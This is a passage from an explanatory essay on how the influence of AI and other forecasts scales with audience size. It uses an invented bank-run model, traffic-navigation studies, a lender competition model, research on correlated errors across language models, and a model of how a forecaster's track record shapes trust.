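A bank can absorb some withdrawals without trouble and then fail when there are slightly more. In this invented example, a bank fails if 15 per cent of its deposits leave in a week. Withdrawals average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and follow a normal distribution. A published warning adds 20 points to withdrawals among the depositors who see it. If s is the share of deposits that those people hold, then

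chance of failure = 1 − Φ((15 − 10 − 20s) / 3)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

| Audience share (invented example) | Average withdrawals | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 20% | 14% | 37% |
| 30% | 16% | 63% |
| 40% | 18% | 84% |
| 50% | 20% | 95% |

The warning has the same effect on each reader throughout the table, but the chance of failure becomes more sensitive to audience size as withdrawals approach the threshold. The first percentage point of audience adds 0.7 points to the chance of failure. At an audience share of 25 per cent, one more point adds 2.7. Above 50 per cent, further growth makes little difference because the bank is already almost certain to fail.

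A researcher who measured the warning's effect when it reached 1 per cent of depositors and multiplied it by 40 would predict a 33 per cent chance of failure when it reached 40 per cent, but the true chance is 84 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the bank. If withdrawals normally averaged 5 per cent, a warning that reached a fifth of depositors would raise the chance of failure only to about 2 per cent.

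The example leaves out depositors who withdraw because they see others doing so. In a real run, they would make the growth steeper, while deposit insurance would make it gentler by reducing each reader's reaction. If the warning added 5 points instead of 20, the chance of failure would reach only 50 per cent even if every depositor saw it.

One forecast can follow both patterns. In the earlier election, candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. Suppose a forecast leads 5 per cent of the A supporters who see it to stay home. A loses about 2,500 votes for each additional tenth of A's supporters who see the forecast, so the change in the vote count is proportional to the number of them it reaches. The winner doesn't change until the forecast reaches about 40 per cent of A's supporters.

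### Drivers who follow the same advice

Readers can also get in one another's way. A forecast that a road will be quiet helps the first drivers who take it, but each of them makes it busier for the next.

In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled 1,500 cars an hour choosing between two roads. The shorter road can carry 900 cars an hour and the longer one 1,800. A third of the drivers without a navigation app take the shorter road, while the app sends its users along whichever road is faster at the time.

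If drivers follow the app closely, its first users all take the short road, and average travel time falls until 27.5 per cent of drivers use the app. Beyond that, each driver who joins the short road still saves time but adds more than that to the combined travel time of the drivers already on it. At about 30 per cent the two roads become equally fast, with 53 per cent of all cars on the short one. Further users then divide between the roads in whatever way keeps the times equal, so the app could triple its audience without changing the traffic.

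With 2,100 cars an hour, the short road fills up when only about 15 per cent of drivers use the app, and cars queue at the entrance. In a more detailed simulation, total travel time on the two roads then fell because fewer cars were getting onto them, so timing only those roads would have missed the queue.

The pattern depends on how closely drivers follow the app as well as how many use it. When drivers in the lighter traffic followed it only loosely, average travel time fell slowly as more of them used it, with no early turning point.

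Larger simulations mostly measure pollution. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of vehicles following an app's route from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and ran each step ten times, changing which vehicles did so. When all vehicles followed an app in heavy traffic, they used 4 to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road than when none did.

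The effect of navigation apps on carbon dioxide emissions differed between cities. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20 to 70 per cent of vehicles followed an app, depending on the app. At high levels of use, Bing Maps raised emissions by 9.1 per cent and Google Maps by 2.2 per cent, compared with no use. In Milan, however, emissions kept falling as more drivers used Google Maps, and were about a fifth lower when all of them did. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps moved traffic onto already busy roads in Rome but onto fairly empty ones in Milan. How far an app can reduce emissions therefore depends on how much spare capacity there is on the roads it recommends.

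Emissions only partly reflect travel time. For *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City. They found that users of the app saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time, and that those it sent a different way saved 12.5 per cent. The traffic data came from the pandemic, when roads were quieter. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) also describes simulations of Los Angeles in which navigation services reduced average travel times. Savings at one level of use don't show what would happen if many more drivers followed the same advice.

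The best evidence from real roads concerns the opposite change, giving drivers more varied advice. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. Google picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and, on alternating days, directed drivers away from them when another route would take a similar time. The advice changed for fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads affected, including those that took the extra traffic.

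Google tested only one level of intervention. If it had rerouted different shares of trips on different treatment days, it could have measured how the benefit grows with the share rerouted and where it stops growing.

### When forecasters compete

An operator's audience also depends on its rivals. In Hardt and colleagues' simplest model, users divide randomly and equally among several identical companies. One company's change reaches only its own users, so with four companies, each has a quarter of a monopoly's performative power. If all four make the same change together, their combined performative power equals a monopoly's.

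Their second model allows people to switch. A company uses a prediction to accept or reject applicants, who can change their characteristics, at a cost, in order to be accepted. A monopoly's performative power P then has an upper limit:

P ≤ 2LG

G is the value of acceptance to an applicant minus the value of the best alternative, and L is the largest change an applicant can make per unit of cost. The factor of 2 is included because an applicant who has already moved as far as is worthwhile in one direction could move equally far in the other.

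If a loan is worth $1,000 more to people than any alternative, they will spend up to $1,000 on meeting the lender's standard. A monopoly has the most power when it can set a different standard for each person, because it can then get each of them to spend as much as they are willing to. If other options are just as good, the loan's extra value, G, is zero and the monopoly has no power.

Now suppose two lenders offer identical loans and each accepts anyone with a credit score above some minimum. Applicants choose whichever lender is better for them, and neither lender will adopt a rule that loses money. Competition pushes both minimums down until the lenders only break even, say at a score of 600. A lender that raised its minimum to 650 would lose its applicants to the other, and one that lowered it to 550 would lose money. Neither can change what applicants do, so each has a performative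 power of zero.

The proof assumes that applicants differ in one characteristic, that a higher value always makes repayment more likely, and that both lenders have settled on the same rule. It also assumes that everyone knows both rules and can switch freely.

AI forecasters meet few of these conditions. Readers can't tell which forecast is more accurate until the event is over, whereas a borrower can see which lender has the lower minimum. Many people will ask only one chatbot. A forecast can also affect people who never chose the forecaster, such as the owners of a bank whose depositors read it.

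More importantly, the zero applies to one company acting alone. If both lenders raised their minimum to 650, applicants below it would have no other lender. Two AI forecasters that make the same mistake have a similar joint effect, even if their makers never coordinated.

On Alexander's question about colds in July 2026, FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers, 7 and 8.8 per cent. If only FutureSearch had published 30 per cent, a customer who consulted both would have had a reason to doubt it, but if both had, the second forecast would have seemed to confirm the first. Two similar answers to one question can't show which errors the systems share. The human forecaster also broadly agreed, so all three may have been about right.

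### How often models make the same mistakes

Agreement among chatbots matters most when the outcome has a threshold. Suppose three chatbots each reach a different 10 per cent of the depositors in the invented example. The bank has a 16 per cent chance of failing if only one of them issues the warning, and a 63 per cent chance if all three do. If each chatbot gives a false warning one time in 20, all three will give one together once in 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if their errors are identical.

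In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k forecasters with correlation r, gives 1.2.

Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so any two forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. If one forecaster gave every event a 40 per cent chance and another gave every event 60 per cent, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Even forecasts picked independently at random, with a standard deviation of 25 points, would have errors correlated at 0.8 if half the events happened. Comparing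 the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove most of this effect.

Questions with several wrong answers provide a cleaner test, because two models can both be wrong without agreeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models that both got a test question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one collection of results and 60 per cent on another. These rates were at least about double the researchers' baselines. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better forecasters won't necessarily be more independent.

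*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of quantities. Across 15 small models, errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. If the errors had been independent, averaging the 15 models would have cut the typical error to just over a quarter of its size. On the main set of questions, averaging didn't reduce the models' bias.

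Neither test involved forecasting, and specialised forecasting systems do research that the tested models did not. Still, the results make it unsafe to count each company's AI as a separate source. To measure the influence of a shared error, a researcher should add up the audiences of all the systems that make it, counting each person once, even if they use several of the systems.

The same is true of navigation apps. The routes that rival apps recommended for the same trips overlapped by 76 per cent on average. When Cornacchia and colleagues simulated drivers using a mixture of apps, the results were much the same as when everyone used the same one.

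### Who consults AI about the future

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people or institutions that ask AI about future events. The nearest figure for the public comes from eToro's 2025 survey, in which 30 per cent of American retail investors used AI for investment decisions. Some of them will have wanted an explanation of a company's accounts instead of a forecast.

The evidence for institutions consists only of examples. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News in October 2026 that hedge funds were usually the quickest buyers. The newspaper also reports that AI systems are flooding Kalshi and Polymarket, which millions of Americans use. People who never consult an AI may therefore see its forecasts as market prices.

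Even an exact count of users would not give the audience share for a particular question. Google Maps has more than 2 billion monthly users, but its influence on one road depends on how many of that road's drivers follow the app that morning. Similarly, a chatbot with an enormous audience might have told only a handful of a bank's depositors anything about the bank. Its maker could estimate the share by counting the users who received a forecast about that bank and surveying depositors about whether they use the chatbot. The survey should also cover forecasts that depositors heard second-hand.

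Spiro looked for signs that AI forecasts had influenced other forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd's forecasts moved an estimated 0.02 points towards the models' forecasts for each point of difference between them (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.07). The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

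It also measured the crowd's new forecast at the first opportunity after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and probably had few users among experienced forecasters. The models whose forecasts Spiro used came out after that. The result is therefore very weak evidence about AI's influence on forecasters in 2026.

### How a record changes trust

The shift per reader depends partly on trust, and trust may change as a forecaster builds up a record. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, model a reader who compares the forecaster's predictions with their own expectations. After each event,

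new trust = tf / (tf + (1 − t)b)

where t is the old level of trust, f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and b is the probability that the reader gave to it. Suppose a reader starts with 50 per cent trust and expects an event with 40 per cent probability, while the forecaster says 80 per cent. If the event happens, trust rises to 67 per cent. If it doesn't, trust falls to 25 per cent.

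In this model, a self-fulfilling forecast increases trust by coming true, which makes readers more likely to act on the next one. Malik and Manzoor's model of growing reliance on the Zestimate works similarly. A self-defeating forecast lowers trust, and with it the chance that readers will act on the next forecast. Góis and colleagues cite the concern that people may lose trust in a pandemic forecast that failed because they acted on it.

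Trust earned through accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result. In the game that Góis and colleagues study, a group avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute to preventing it. If a trusted forecast says that more than enough will contribute, each member concludes that their own contribution isn't needed, and nobody contributes. The forecaster is then retrained and predicts that nobody will. Each member now expects that contributing alone would be useless, so the forecast is perfectly accurate and the group fails. In a large group where everyone sees and fully trusts the forecast, repeated retraining for accuracy almost always leads to this outcome.

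No one seems to have measured how an AI forecaster's real record affects how willing people are to act on its forecasts. The earlier experiment on sitcom ratings comes closest, but it varied only how the researchers described the system. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A company could show this result to a random half of its users and compare how closely the two halves follow its next forecasts.

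### Evidence at more than one audience size

Only a few studies compare audiences of different sizes, and the most detailed of them are simulations.

| Evidence | Audiences compared | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Toso and colleagues | 0 to 100% of drivers | A mathematical model and simulated traffic |
| Cornacchia and colleagues | Eleven levels, from 0 to 100% of vehicles | Simulated traffic in three cities |
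| Arora and Kreidieh | No trips rerouted, or fewer than 2% | Real traffic in ten cities |
| ChatGPT outages | ChatGPT's usual users, or none | Real share trading |
| Polls before Swiss referendums | Cantons with more or less newspaper coverage | Real votes |

The Swiss polls are the best evidence from real events that a forecast's influence grows with its audience, since close polls raised turnout more where newspapers covered them more. But newspaper coverage is only a rough measure of how many voters saw a poll, so the comparison doesn't show whether influence grew in proportion to audience size.

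Most other claims about larger audiences are extrapolations. The letters to home sellers, for example, can't show how prices would change if a whole city received them. No study has measured the chance of a bank run at several levels of exposure to an AI's warning, and the steep growth in the invented example follows from the numbers chosen for it.

Starting with a very small audience is cautious but makes the effect much harder to measure. With the invented bank's numbers, an experiment in which 10 per cent of depositors saw the warning would need about 120 banks in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. At 1 per cent of depositors, it would need about 15,500. Nobody should run this experiment on real banks, but the same arithmetic applies to harmless outcomes with a threshold, such as whether a crowdfunding campaign reaches its target. An AI company could randomly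 vary the share of potential backers who see its forecast for each campaign. It would need to test at least three different shares, because two can't show whether the effect grows steadily or jumps suddenly.
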